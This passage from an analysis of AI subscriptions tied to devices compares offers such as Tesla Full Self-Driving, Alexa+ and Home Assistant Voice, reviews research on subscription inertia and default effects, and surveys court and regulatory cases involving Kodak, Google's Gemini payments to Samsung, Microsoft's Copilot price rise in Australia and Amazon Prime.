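Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and follows a route while the driver watches the road. Until February 2026, US buyers could pay $8,000 for it once or $99 a month. Tesla then stopped selling it outright and left only the subscription. Monthly payments would take nearly seven years to reach $8,000, so many drivers will pay less than before, especially those who want the system for one long trip. Those who keep their cars for a decade will pay more. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has also said that the fee will rise as the software improves, an increase that drivers who bought the system outright do not face.

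Tesla had also just removed automatic lane steering from the standard equipment on its new cars in the US, leaving cruise control that adjusts to the traffic ahead. New buyers who want lane steering therefore need the subscription too.

The system runs on a computer inside the car, so another mile of driving costs Tesla almost nothing. Under the test set out at the start, charging for a function that runs on the device is evidence against server costs as the reason for the fee. Tesla spends heavily on training and updating the software, but it also had those costs when it sold the system for a single payment. The February change was to how often Tesla gets paid.

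### AI without a fee, and fees without a device

Some AI devices have no compulsory fee because the AI runs in the owner's home. Home Assistant is free software for controlling lights, heating and other equipment from a small computer. In December 2024, its commercial partner, Nabu Casa, launched a $59 voice device for it, the Home Assistant Voice Preview Edition. Owners can process speech on their own machine and choose which AI model answers, such as one from OpenAI or Google, or one running at home. A locally run setup would keep working if Nabu Casa closed.

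This is good evidence that a voice assistant doesn't technically require a subscription or a tie to one firm, but weaker evidence that most people have a practical alternative. The buyer needs a separate computer to run the software, a more powerful one to understand free-form speech without the cloud, and some patience to set it all up. Nabu Casa also earns recurring revenue from an optional cloud service, priced at $6.50 a month at launch, but the owner can decline it and keep the device's main function.

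Large manufacturers also sell devices that run AI locally. Microsoft's Copilot+ PCs, a class of Windows laptops that went on sale in 2024, use their own chip to translate captions and search a record of the user's past activity, without a monthly charge. Apple also offers free on-device features. Buyers pay for the computing in the price of the hardware.

Companies also commonly sell AI subscriptions that aren't tied to a device. ChatGPT and Claude work on phones and computers from many makers, as do agents such as Claude Code, which can write and run programs. Tom's Guide pointed out that the $19.99 fee for Alexa+ is in line with what other AI services charge, including Gemini. Monthly fees are evidently the usual way to sell AI that runs on servers, whether or not the seller makes speakers, so a fee for AI on a speaker is weak evidence of a plan to exploit speaker owners. Terms that depend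 on owning the device are stronger evidence, such as Apple's limit per device or Amazon's refusal to offer free Alexa+ on an Echo when it offers free chat in a browser.

### The offers side by side

Prices are for the US. A year marks a launch price or an earlier price that may since have changed.

| Device and price | Works with no further fee | Costs extra | Another firm's assistant | How the AI is attached |
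|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17, $799 (2025) | The phone, on-device AI, Siri AI up to a daily limit | More Siri AI with iCloud+, $2.99 to $59.99 a month | Runs as an app | Free up to a limit, then part of a wider membership |
| Echo Dot, $99.99 | Original Alexa | Alexa+, $19.99 a month or with Prime at $14.99 | Only through a phone, using the Echo as a Bluetooth speaker | Part of a wider membership |
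| Fire TV Stick, $40 (2025) | Alexa+ for finding shows, questions and basic home control | Routines, some Ring functions, advanced Home Modes; same fees as Echo | Not as the built-in assistant | Switched on automatically, with gated features |
| Google Home Speaker, $99.99 (2025) | Features that were free before Home Premium | Home Premium, $10 or $20 a month | Only through a phone, over Bluetooth | Gated features, also part of a wider membership |
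| Galaxy S25, $799.99 (2025) | Basic Galaxy AI | Possible future charges for enhanced features | Owner can choose the default assistant | Free and preinstalled |
| Bee wristband, $49.99 (2025) | Very little | Subscription, $19 a month (2025) | No | Device depends on the service |
| Tesla Model 3, $36,990 (2025) | The car, traffic-aware cruise control | Full Self-Driving (Supervised), $99 a month (2026) | No | Gated feature |
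| Home Assistant Voice, $59 (2024) | Voice control through the owner's own computer | Optional cloud service, $6.50 a month (2024) | Owner chooses the AI model | Not attached |

The phones are the most open to rival AI services and, apart from the car, the most expensive devices in the table. An iPhone owner who uses up the free Siri AI allowance can open ChatGPT instead, although it won't have the same access to the phone's messages and settings. An Echo owner needs a phone to do the same. The ease of switching on an iPhone limits what Apple can gain from a small free allowance, because users who run out may go to a competitor's app instead of paying for iCloud+.

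Few of these products clearly fit razor-and-blades pricing. Bee comes closest, with a cheap device that needs an expensive service. Echo speakers have fit it in the past, and the $40 Fire TV Stick may still. Google's speaker might fit, but its price and fee are consistent with either a profit or a loss on the hardware. The iPhone doesn't fit, given Apple's margins on its products, and a $37,000 car isn't cheap enough to fit.

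Comparing a year's fee with the price of the device can suggest which products to examine, but it can also mislead. The fee is 4.6 times the device's price for Bee, 2.4 times for an Echo Dot with Alexa+ alone, and about 15% of the price for an iPhone with the 2 TB plan. By this measure, Home Assistant's device, at 1.3 times, fits the razor-and-blades model better than Google's speaker, at 1.2. Yet the owner of Home Assistant's device can decline the fee and use another firm's AI, so Nabu Casa can't rely on lock-in to recover a loss on the hardware.

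OpenAI is reportedly planning a speaker for 2027 at $300 to $400. If the reports are right, it will cost at least three times as much as an Echo Dot, and OpenAI will have less need to recover the cost of the hardware later. OpenAI would also be adding a device to an existing subscription business, since millions of people already pay for ChatGPT. It is not yet known how much the speaker will do without a subscription.

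## What experiments and billing records show about subscriptions and defaults

Researchers need billing records or an experiment to measure how many people keep paying for something they no longer want. Economists have such evidence for newspapers, entertainment, security services and search engines. None of it comes from devices with an AI service attached, so it shows how strong the effects of subscriptions and defaults can be, but not how strong they are for speakers and phones.

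### When a payment card expires

A subscription usually renews unless the subscriber cancels it. But when a card expires or is lost, the subscriber usually has to enter the new card's details, so doing nothing ends the subscription. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used these moments to look for people who had been paying out of inertia.

Researchers used data from a large US card network to follow about 635,000 subscriptions to ten big services, which they had agreed not to name. Banks had replaced the subscribers' cards 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. The share of original subscribers still paying fell by 2 percentage points in an ordinary month and by 8 points a month in the two months around a card's replacement. Spending on gas and groceries with the same accounts recovered completely after the replacement, so people probably weren't moving their spending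 to another card.

Einav and colleagues estimated what this inertia is worth to sellers by fitting a model in which subscribers have a certain chance each month of considering whether to cancel. The chance averaged 18%, or about once every five and a half months. Inattentive subscribers brought in 87% more revenue on average than simulated subscribers who reconsidered every month. The increase ranged from 14% for one service to 230% for another, whose subscribers stayed for 14.2 months instead of the 3.9 months predicted for attentive ones.

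A second model, in which everybody pays attention but finds it a nuisance to cancel, gave an average increase of 120%. The billing records can't show which model is right, though Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the bigger cause. The remedy depends on the cause, since a reminder helps people who have forgotten a subscription, while easier cancellation helps those who have been putting it off. In *Discussion*, a set of comments on the paper, Strulov-Shlain agrees that much of sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers, but adds that it is unclear how bad this is without knowing why they stay.

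Inertia on this scale could determine whether a cheap device makes money. The hypothetical speaker from the earlier examples breaks even at an average attach rate of 12%. If inertia makes people keep paying 87% longer, the rate with attentive owners would be only about 6.4%, and the maker would lose money. The maker's managers may not know this, because forgotten and valued subscriptions look the same in their accounts.

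The effect was much larger among the 1.4% of customers who had used their card for a cash advance, which is an expensive way to borrow. In both models, requiring all subscribers to make an active choice every six months would remove a little under half of the extra revenue.

These estimates assume that the same people would sign up whatever the renewal terms, and that sellers wouldn't change their prices. They also assume that anyone who leaves never returns, although about 20% of those who stopped for at least two months came back during the study. That makes the estimates too high. On the other hand, some sellers may receive new card details automatically, which would hide part of the inertia.

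The study would be hard to repeat for the AI services in the previous section. Einav and colleagues had to leave out merchants that also sell many other things, because a card record doesn't show what the customer bought. Apple and Amazon are merchants of that kind.

### When people see the renewal coming

Billing records only include people who signed up, but *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) also covers people who didn't. In the summer of 2018, a large European newspaper showed trial offers to about 1.4 million readers who had reached its paywall. It randomly assigned readers to see either a trial that would turn into a paid subscription unless they canceled or one that would end unless they renewed it. It also randomly varied the trial's length (two or four weeks) and price (free or €0.99). Both kinds of trial required payment details, and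 the full price afterward was the same, eventually reaching €34.99 a month.

Offering automatic renewal reduced the number of readers who took out any subscription during the trial period by 35%. For several months afterward, readers who had seen this offer spent up to 38% more days subscribed than the others, because those who had accepted it were slow to leave. The difference then shrank and had reversed by the end of the study. Over the whole period of about 20 months, 23% fewer of the readers offered automatic renewal ever subscribed.

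Many people whose newspaper subscriptions renewed automatically after a trial weren't reading the paper. Miller and colleagues looked at 85 people who had accepted a two-week trial with automatic renewal and were still subscribed when it ended. About half of them didn't visit the newspaper's website at all in the next two weeks. Among 75 people who had actively subscribed after a trial without automatic renewal, 91% visited.

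Miller and colleagues estimate that 46% of the people in their model are inert, meaning that each month they have an 85% chance of failing to cancel a subscription they don't want. At that rate, they take nearly seven months on average to cancel. This is close to the estimate from the card records, although the two studies used very different methods. But about 92% of the inert people know they are inert and take it into account before signing up. That figure falls to 83% when the model is fitted to a different group of subscribers.

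The two studies are therefore compatible. Subscribers are very slow to leave, and many other people don't subscribe because they expect to be slow to leave. A manager who looks only at customers will miss the second group. Among people who took a trial at this newspaper, those whose trial renewed automatically were 13 times as likely to go on to pay for at least a month as those whose trial didn't.

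Automatic renewal was less clearly bad for the newspaper. It brought in about 2.5 cents more per reader over the study, although by month 16 the difference was no longer statistically significant. Miller and colleagues suggest that trials that end without renewing may serve the firm better in the long run because they attract more subscribers. That is plausible for a newspaper that also sells advertising, but the revenue figures don't show it.

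Only 0.28% of the readers subscribed during the trial period, so the results depend on the behavior of a few thousand people. Readers who distrusted the offer could also refuse it by closing a window. A phone buyer who distrusts a bundled AI trial can likewise decline it if the trial starts only when the buyer enters a card number. If the maker already has the card and starts the trial itself, the buyer would have to cancel in time or choose another phone, and few people are likely to turn down an $800 phone because of a $20 subscription. Foresight probably protects people less when the service comes with something else they want.

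The experiment also suggests that trials don't always persuade people of a product's value. Making the trial free instead of charging €0.99 attracted somewhat more readers but had no detectable lasting effect on subscriptions. Miller and colleagues estimate that only about 0.1% of people who took a four-week trial came to value the newspaper enough to keep paying because of the trial. However, readers already knew the newspaper from its free articles, and people may have more to learn about an AI assistant.

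A long trial also gives people more time to forget about it. In the theoretical model in *Trial Length, Pricing, and Rationally Inattentive Customers*, Nguyen (2025) assumes that attention fades during a trial, so a longer one earns more from people who fail to cancel. The year of Google AI Pro that came with the Pixel 10 Pro was 13 times as long as the longest trial in the newspaper experiment.

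### Inattention, habit and preference

Some attached services are free and rely on being the default. The owner of a new laptop may use its preset search engine because it is the best one, because they are used to it, or because they have never thought about it. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these reasons.

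They recruited American desktop users in spring 2024 and installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. Their analysis covers the 1,461 people who kept it for two months. About 96% of the participants used Google at the start. The researchers assigned these Google users to different groups at random:

| What the researchers did | Bing's share of the group's searches by the end |
|---|---|
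| Showed them something unrelated to search | 1% |
| Asked them to choose a default search engine and helped them set it | 2.5% |
| Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 22% |
| Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone | About 40% |

Almost everyone who simply had to choose stayed with Google. Taken alone, this would suggest that Google's default position hardly matters, because people prefer Google anyway.

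In one experiment, people who preferred Google were paid to try Bing for two weeks. When they later had to choose a search engine with no more money at stake, 33% of those who had switched kept Bing. In an exit survey of people who had stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it (they could give both reasons). They had preferred Google partly because they had never used anything else. The experiment can't fully separate what they learned about Bing from the habit they formed.

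The clearest evidence of inattention comes from the group that changed its default for two days. Of those who accepted the offer, 46% were still using Bing two months later, although they could have gone back to Google at any time. Among those who stayed, 38% said they preferred Bing, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort. Allcott and colleagues estimate that about a third of users never reconsider their default, and that switching actually takes negligible effort.

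An offer of $1 for two weeks moved 31% of the group's searches to Bing, but $25 moved only 74%. Many people hardly care which search engine they use, while others care a great deal.

It is difficult to choose a good default for everybody. In Allcott and colleagues' model, making Bing the default in every browser would raise its market share by 39 percentage points but leave consumers worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year each, because many would be stuck with a search engine they liked less. Showing people a list of search engines when they first install Chrome would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 points. If browsers started with Bing and asked people to choose some time later, Google's share would fall by 15 points and consumers would be about as well off as before. The equivalent for a speaker would be to switch the AI on for a few weeks, then turn it off unless the owner asked to keep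 it.

Some groups were small, including the one that changed its default for two days, which had 136 people. The sample was younger and better educated than the US population, and the experiment left out phones. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation.

In August, Amazon automatically moved Fire TV owners to Alexa+. This resembles the two-day default change, except that nobody paid the owners or asked them first. If most of them are still using Alexa+ next year, usage figures alone won't show how many have come to like it and how many haven't got around to changing it.

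### Choice screens on phones

Since March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Apple and Google to show many phone users a list of browsers to choose from. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared daily use of Firefox in the 27 EU countries and 43 others from 2022 to 2025. It estimates that, from the fifteenth month onward, Firefox use in the EU was 113% higher on Apple devices than it would have been without the rule, and 12% higher on Android.

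How a company presents a choice can matter as much as whether it offers one. Apple showed the list of browsers to people who already owned an iPhone or iPad, while Android showed it mainly on new devices. Apple's later version also replaced Safari, its own browser, with the chosen one in the row of apps at the bottom of the screen. On most Android phones, Google's Chrome stayed in that row whatever the owner chose. Akesson and colleagues roughly estimate the increase at 33% to 68% among Android users who saw the list.

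The percentages exaggerate the difference in the number of people affected, because Firefox had more than four times as many daily users on Android as on Apple devices in the EU. The study can't show which browsers people left, because its data covers only Firefox. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the researchers.

*The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)* (Vasquez Duque, 2025) reaches a much less encouraging conclusion about the same law, estimating that it reduced Google's share of searches by less than 1% and Chrome's share of browsing by less than 2.5%. Both studies can be right, because doubling the users of a browser with 1% of the market matters a great deal to its maker but takes at most one percentage point from the market leader.

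Vasquez Duque expected a small effect because he thinks market shares mostly reflect what people prefer. But in the search experiment, a third of the people who tried the rival for two weeks ended up preferring it, which is a reason to doubt that his explanation is sufficient. His own account of Turkey also suggests that defaults affect market share considerably. After regulators there stopped Google from requiring phone makers to preset its search engine, Huawei switched its phones to Yandex. This contributed to a shift of about 10% of the market, without a choice screen.

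A screen that 98% of people click through without changing anything still gives the other 2% an easy way to opt out. Even if its effect on the market is small, it can be valuable to an owner who wants a phone without its maker's assistant. Market shares are therefore a poor measure of whether people are free to refuse, though they measure competition well.

### What is missing for AI

It is hard to find experiments that vary which AI assistant a device starts with or whether a trial of an AI plan renews automatically, or measurements of what buyers would pay for the AI in a device. There is more evidence that companies use these defaults. *Imposing AI* (2025) describes apps that switch AI features on without asking and make them awkward to turn off. The exercise app Strava, for example, introduced AI comments on people's workouts with no way to disable them. But these examples don't show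 how many users would have refused the features if asked.

The survey *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that ChatGPT was the first AI model for 71.9% of its users, and that these users rated it more highly than those who had come from another service. This may be due to habit, or people who tried ChatGPT first and disliked it may have already left.

Research on willingness to pay has so far covered AI services on their own. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) asked people to choose between hypothetical AI plans that differed in price and data handling. People may be willing to pay more in a hypothetical choice than they would in a real purchase.

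*PRISM-X* (2026) sets out a method that uses real money. Participants talk to four AI models and state the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each. The researchers then pick one of the models at random. If the bid is at least as high as the cost of providing the service, the participant gets the subscription at cost, and otherwise nothing happens. Someone who bids £5 for a service that costs £3 to provide pays £3. The bid can't change the price, so the best strategy is to bid honestly.

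The same method could measure what people would pay for the AI in a speaker. It should also allow for people who would pay to have the AI removed, like the buyer in the earlier bundling example who disliked the microphones.

### An experiment on the device itself

The most direct test would offer shoppers the same speaker at the same price, but randomly assign them to three groups. The first group would see a speaker with the AI service switched on and a free trial that renews at $10 a month. The second would see one with the service switched off, though owners could start the same trial and renew it if they wished. The third would see one without the service.

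The researchers would have to assign the offers before anyone bought a speaker, and count the people who chose not to buy. Otherwise they would make the same mistake as the manager who looks only at customers. If fewer people bought the first speaker than the second, that would suggest that buyers foresee unwanted charges, as the newspaper's readers did. If the third speaker sold best, that would indicate that some people don't want the service in their home even when it is switched off.

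After a year, the researchers would ask all the owners to choose whether to keep paying, and would end the service for anyone who didn't answer. Suppose 30% of owners in the first group and 10% in the second were paying before the question, and 16% and 10% chose to pay afterward. Inertia would explain 14 percentage points of the original 20-point gap, because those owners dropped the service when they had to decide. The other 6 points would come from owners who had grown to like the service, or got used to it, because it was switched on.

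The experiment would need only about 2,000 buyers in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between attach rates of 12% and 15%. Researchers would have to include many more shoppers to get that many buyers, because most people who see an offer don't buy.

A similar test on phones may be possible without the maker's help. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes an experiment with 15 groups in which some participants run a small program that changes the default search engine on their own iPhones, but it does not yet report results. Apple would have to let such a program change the assistant as well. The test would also miss anyone who had refused to buy the phone, because participants would already own one.

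Device makers are best placed to run a full experiment on subscriptions and defaults because they control the settings and know who pays. Amazon could have run part of it in August by moving Fire TV households to Alexa+ in random order, asking some first, and recording how many in each group switched back.

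## What courts and regulators have established

Lawsuits can make companies hand over documents and answer questions under oath, which few would do for a researcher. How much a case establishes depends on how far it got. An allegation is one side's claim. A settlement ends a dispute, usually without the company admitting anything. An order binds the company, sometimes before anyone has proved that it broke the law. A finding by a judge or jury after hearing both sides is the strongest evidence, though a higher court can still overturn it.

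### Kodak and the locked-in owner

In the early 1980s, independent firms began repairing Kodak's photocopiers and microfilm machines for much less than Kodak charged. According to the evidence these firms later presented, Kodak responded by refusing to sell parts to owners who hired them, and got the makers of its parts to stop supplying the firms. Many of the firms closed, and some owners who preferred them had to use Kodak's repair service. Eighteen of the firms sued in 1987, alleging that Kodak had unlawfully tied its repair service to its parts.

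In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), Kodak argued that competition to sell copiers would keep repairs cheap, a claim Borenstein and colleagues later examined. Kodak offered no market data and asked the courts to adopt this reasoning as a legal rule, which the US Supreme Court refused to do by six votes to three.

Kodak drove out independent repair companies, although if its theory were right, it should have welcomed them because cheap repairs would have helped it sell more copiers. Repair prices rose, and there was no evidence that equipment sales had fallen.

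The Court gave two reasons why the theory might fail. First, buyers can't easily work out what a machine will cost over its life, since they would need to know how often it will break down and what the maker will charge for parts years later. Some government buyers also paid for machines and repairs from separate budgets, so nobody added the two together. Second, people who already owned an expensive machine faced high switching costs.

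Kodak also argued that large, careful buyers would keep prices down for everyone. The Court doubted this, because a seller can offer those buyers a separate deal. Kodak, for example, still sold parts to owners who did their own repairs, and these owners were likely to be large companies.

The US government, which supported Kodak, suggested that cheap copiers might make up for expensive repairs. But Kodak had never claimed to sell copiers cheaply. It said its prices were comparable to its rivals' and that it wanted to profit from both copiers and repairs. A company that loses money on speakers could argue that low device prices offset later charges more convincingly than Apple could for the iPhone.

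The 1992 decision only allowed the case to go to trial, and the Court said Kodak's arguments might still prove correct. A jury later found that Kodak had unlawfully monopolized the market, and a federal appeals court upheld Kodak's liability in 1997.

Justice Scalia's dissent in *Kodak* warned of "a torrent of litigation", as quoted in Carlton Fields' *Say Cheese*. But other courts soon made such cases hard to win. Faegre Drinker's *The Fall of the Kodak Aftermarket Doctrine* (2004) described the doctrine as dying a slow death. Several appeals courts wanted evidence that the seller had changed its policy after customers were locked in. In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), the appeals court that had ruled against Kodak held that a plaintiff who treats one brand's aftermarket as a separate market must show, among other things, that buyers didn't generally know about the restriction when they bought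 the device. Epic hadn't shown that iPhone buyers were generally unaware of Apple's restrictions on apps.

By this standard, someone who could have looked up the price of Alexa+ before buying an Echo has a weak case. Owners have a stronger case against a firm that starts charging for a function they already had. But if the firm's terms allowed it to make changes at any time, as Apple's do, it could argue that it had warned buyers.

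### Google's payments for Gemini

Phone makers can earn money from an AI service that another company runs. In the spring of 2025, Peter Fitzgerald, a Google vice president, testified that Google had been paying Samsung since January to preinstall Gemini. The contract was to last at least two years. It gave Samsung a fixed monthly payment for each device with Gemini and a share of what Google earned from the app's subscriptions and advertising, according to Nylen's *Google paid Samsung ‘enormous sums’ for Gemini AI app installs*. A government lawyer called the fixed payment an "enormous sum", but NDTV's *Google Admits Paying Enormous Sum Of Money To Samsung To Preinstall Gemini* reports that neither side disclosed the amount.

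The testimony is strong evidence that an attached AI service can bring a device maker recurring revenue. Samsung receives money whether or not the phone's owner opens Gemini, and more if the owner subscribes. The testimony doesn't establish that Samsung chose Gemini for the money, because Samsung may also have thought Gemini was the best assistant available.

Fitzgerald was testifying in a case about search engines. After a nine-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search (US Department of Justice, *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*, 2025). Google had done so largely by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make it the default search engine. Mehta did not find the Gemini contract illegal, but he included Gemini in the remedy to stop Google from using the same methods again.

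The remedy, which Mehta set out in September 2025 and which Picker (2025), in *Antitrust*, reproduces, places four limits on Google's contracts:

- Google can't make a license for its app store or another app depend on the device maker also installing Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or Gemini.
- It can't make a share of revenue from one of those four products depend on the maker also installing another.
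- It can't make such payments depend on keeping a product in place for more than a year.
- It can't stop a partner from offering a rival search engine, browser or AI product.

The two sides then argued over the wording. Google wanted to be able to license Maps or YouTube only to manufacturers that also took Gemini, arguing that it had no market power in AI and that Microsoft was doing much the same with its AI assistant, Copilot. Mehta rejected this in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued on December 5, noting that the only evidence about Microsoft was the word of Google's lawyer. Google also preferred multi-year contracts that partners could leave annually. Mehta required the contracts to end after one year, because Google's partners had tended to renew without seriously considering anyone else.

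These limits help manufacturers more than owners. Google can still pay to have Gemini preinstalled, because Mehta rejected a ban on payments, citing the harm it would do to other companies. He also declined to require choice screens. Samsung can put a different assistant on its phones, but the judgment doesn't give their owners a right to remove Gemini. The judgment defines a device as a phone, tablet, laptop or desktop computer, so it doesn't cover smart speakers.

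Both sides have appealed. Google filed its notice in January 2026. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports that Google wants the appeals court to throw out the finding that it broke the law, or at least the orders to share data and search results with competitors. The Justice Department and the states filed their notice in February (Bloomberg, *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). They argue that Mehta never properly decided whether a payment ban was necessary. The appeals court had not scheduled a hearing when the government filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (US Department of Justice, 2026) on October 21.

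In *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026), a brief supporting the ban, the advocacy group American Economic Liberties Project alleges that Google is now using payments to dominate AI as it did search. Payments probably helped Gemini spread, but people also use it because it is a capable model, and its growth alone doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

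### The hidden Microsoft 365 plan

The closest documented case of a company hiding an option to decline AI involves Microsoft 365, a subscription to software such as Word and Excel that runs on computers from many makers. On October 31, 2024, Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family plans in Australia and announced higher prices. The annual price rose from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan.

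In October 2025, the ACCC, Australia's consumer and competition regulator, sued Microsoft, alleging that it misled about 2.7 million subscribers when it added Copilot to their plans and raised the price. Subscribers could keep their existing features at the old price, without Copilot, by moving to a "Classic" plan, but Microsoft's two emails and blog post about the change didn't mention it. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, subscribers had to select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page to find the offer. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid the plan to keep more people on the more expensive ones.

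If all 2.7 million subscribers had renewed at the higher price, they would have paid an extra A$108 million a year if all were on the Family plan, or A$135 million if all were on the Personal plan. The true figure is lower because some found the Classic plan or left.

Microsoft apologized and offered refunds ten days after the lawsuit, Dudley-Nicholson reported in *Microsoft offers refunds to 3 million Australians after AI subscription confusion*. Customers could switch to Classic and get a refund, or do nothing and stay on their current plan, according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. Anyone who overlooked the email therefore kept paying for Copilot.

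Microsoft is still fighting the case, and the court has not yet ruled. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), a July analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, reports that Microsoft admits the price increases and accepts that its emails and first blog post left out the Classic plan, but denies that it misled anyone. Microsoft argues that a software subscription always involves new features, and that Classic was a temporary "retention offer" for people about to leave. Its emails told subscribers how to manage or cancel their plans, and a blog post in January 2025 did mention Classic. Maddocks thinks Microsoft will have difficulty with these arguments, because a message that sets out a customer's choices can mislead by omitting a cheaper one.

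Whatever the court decides, it is undisputed that Microsoft could supply the programs without Copilot and was willing to do so at the old price, at least for a while. Neither engineering nor running costs therefore forced it to put everyone on the new plan. The retention offer also let Microsoft charge less only to customers who were ready to leave. In the earlier bundling examples, a seller gains by letting people who dislike the AI buy the product without it. Microsoft could get some of that gain while still collecting the higher price from people who would have chosen Classic if they had known about it.

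Microsoft 365 differs from a speaker or a phone in two important ways. A subscriber who leaves Microsoft 365 can keep using the same computer, whereas a device owner may have to replace the hardware. But a subscriber who cancels loses Word and Excel unless they buy them another way, while an Echo still has the original Alexa.

Other regulators have started investigating the same conduct. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened an investigation on June 26, concerned that Microsoft had put customers on the more expensive plan by default. According to Calatayud's *Microsoft Probed in Italy Over Pricing of AI Bundles*, Microsoft said it would cooperate. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its own investigation on July 27. In *Microsoft* (2026), the CMA emphasizes that it has made no finding and promises an update by the end of the year. Because all three investigations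 concern one company's price change, they are not independent evidence that the practice is common.

### Amazon Prime and a robot vacuum

In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a case about Prime, the membership that now includes Alexa+. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had alleged that Amazon signed up millions of people without their clear consent and made it hard for them to cancel. According to its complaint, canceling online used to take at least six clicks over four pages, in a process that Amazon employees called "Iliad", after Homer's long epic about the Trojan War.

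The settlement required Amazon to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million people. The refunds average about $43 per person, or roughly three months of Prime at the current monthly price. Amazon also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. The first refunds went automatically to people who had signed up through the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in a year.

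Amazon admitted no wrongdoing and said it had always followed the law. But shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that it had broken the law by taking customers' billing details before disclosing the terms of Prime. The FTC's other claims remain allegations. The case did not address whether people joined Prime for Alexa+, because the FTC sued in 2023, before the assistant existed. Still, Amazon is now under an order to make it easy to refuse or leave Prime, the membership through which it sells Alexa+.

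The strongest recent result for device owners concerns Neato robot vacuums, whose cloud services shut down. The Italian Competition Authority opened an investigation in April 2026, and on November 19 it accepted binding commitments from the responsible companies, part of Germany's Vorwerk group. Customers across Europe who bought a Neato vacuum on or after October 1, 2020 can exchange a newer model for a new Vorwerk one, or an older model for a €500 voucher. Vorwerk also extended its warranty on digital services for the new vacuum, including security updates, to 10 years.

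This outcome was negotiated and sets no general rule that a device must keep working without its service. Owners have to hand back the old vacuum, and the replacement or voucher keeps them as customers of the same group. Still, the cost of replacing so many machines gives other makers a reason to consider what will happen to their devices before they switch off a server.

In October the Italian authority also began investigating Suno, an AI music service, over terms that seem to let the company change its service and prices without giving a reason. This is only an allegation so far, and Suno doesn't sell devices, but device makers often reserve similar powers.

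### What European law requires of phones

The European Union's Digital Markets Act tries to give owners choices without waiting for them to prove harm. It applies to certain services of very large firms, which it calls gatekeepers. Android and iOS are among them. Three of the law's duties matter most here:

| Duty | What the firm must do | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstalling | Let owners easily remove apps | Apps that are essential to the system or device and that other firms can't offer separately |
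| Defaults | Let owners easily change settings that steer them to the firm's own services | The duty to show a list of choices covers only search engines, browsers and assistants that the EU has formally designated |
| Access | Give other firms free use of the same phone functions that its own services use | Necessary and proportionate measures to protect the system |

In its first round of decisions in 2023, the European Commission, which enforces the law, did not designate any voice assistant or the software on Echo speakers. Assistants therefore had no equivalent of the browser choice screens described earlier. An owner's right to remove an app is also of limited use if the AI is part of the operating system, because the firm can argue that the AI is essential.

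The duty to provide access may therefore matter more. A rival assistant that can't respond to a spoken name while the phone is locked, or see what is on the screen, is a poor substitute even if it is easy to install. On January 27, 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must let other AI services use the Android functions that Gemini uses. It set itself a six-month deadline. Such proceedings don't amount to a finding that a company has broken the law.

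The main decisions on iOS came in 2025. In March, the European Commission ordered Apple to open functions such as notifications and automatic pairing to other firms' watches and headphones, with deadlines that ran into 2026. Apple challenged the order in court. In April, the Commission closed a separate investigation after Apple made it easier to change defaults and let owners delete more of its apps, including Safari. The March order helps iPhone owners who want another company's watch, but it doesn't give ChatGPT the same access to the phone as Siri.

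### Security, integration and cost

Apple says opening its system in this way would expose private information, such as the contents of notifications, to companies that may not protect it. Google has objected to the Android proceedings on similar grounds, saying more rules could harm privacy, security and innovation. The concern is reasonable, because an assistant that can read messages and operate other apps could do a lot of damage. The European law lets a firm restrict access to address this concern, but the firm has to justify each restriction.

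*Kodak* suggests a way to test such justifications. Kodak said it had to control repairs because customers would blame its machines for other firms' bad work. The Supreme Court observed that Kodak let customers repair their own machines, although they could make the same mistakes. It also found it odd that Kodak claimed its customers could calculate a copier's lifetime cost but couldn't tell a bad repair from a bad machine. Similarly, a security argument for excluding rival assistants would be weaker if the phone maker gave the same access to a partner that paid for it.

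Courts sometimes accept a company's argument that its products are too integrated to separate. Google told Judge Mehta that it had been unable to separate its Chrome browser from ChromeOS, the operating system on Chromebook laptops, and he excluded those laptops from the judgment. In its appeal, Google says Apple and Mozilla chose a single default search engine because it gave their users a better experience. Mehta had found that the default search contracts still shut out competitors.

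Firms have said less in these cases about the cost of running AI. Microsoft justified its higher prices by the value it had added over the years. In its legal defense, the company says these were the first increases in Australia, apart from currency adjustments, since it introduced the plans in about 2013 and 2014. These reasons may make the increase fair, but they don't explain why the emails left out the plan without AI.

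### What gets to court

Regulators have limited staff, so they look for conduct that affects many people and that they have a good chance of proving unlawful. The companies here are among the largest in the world, so the cases can't show how often an ordinary maker of cameras or speakers behaves the same way.

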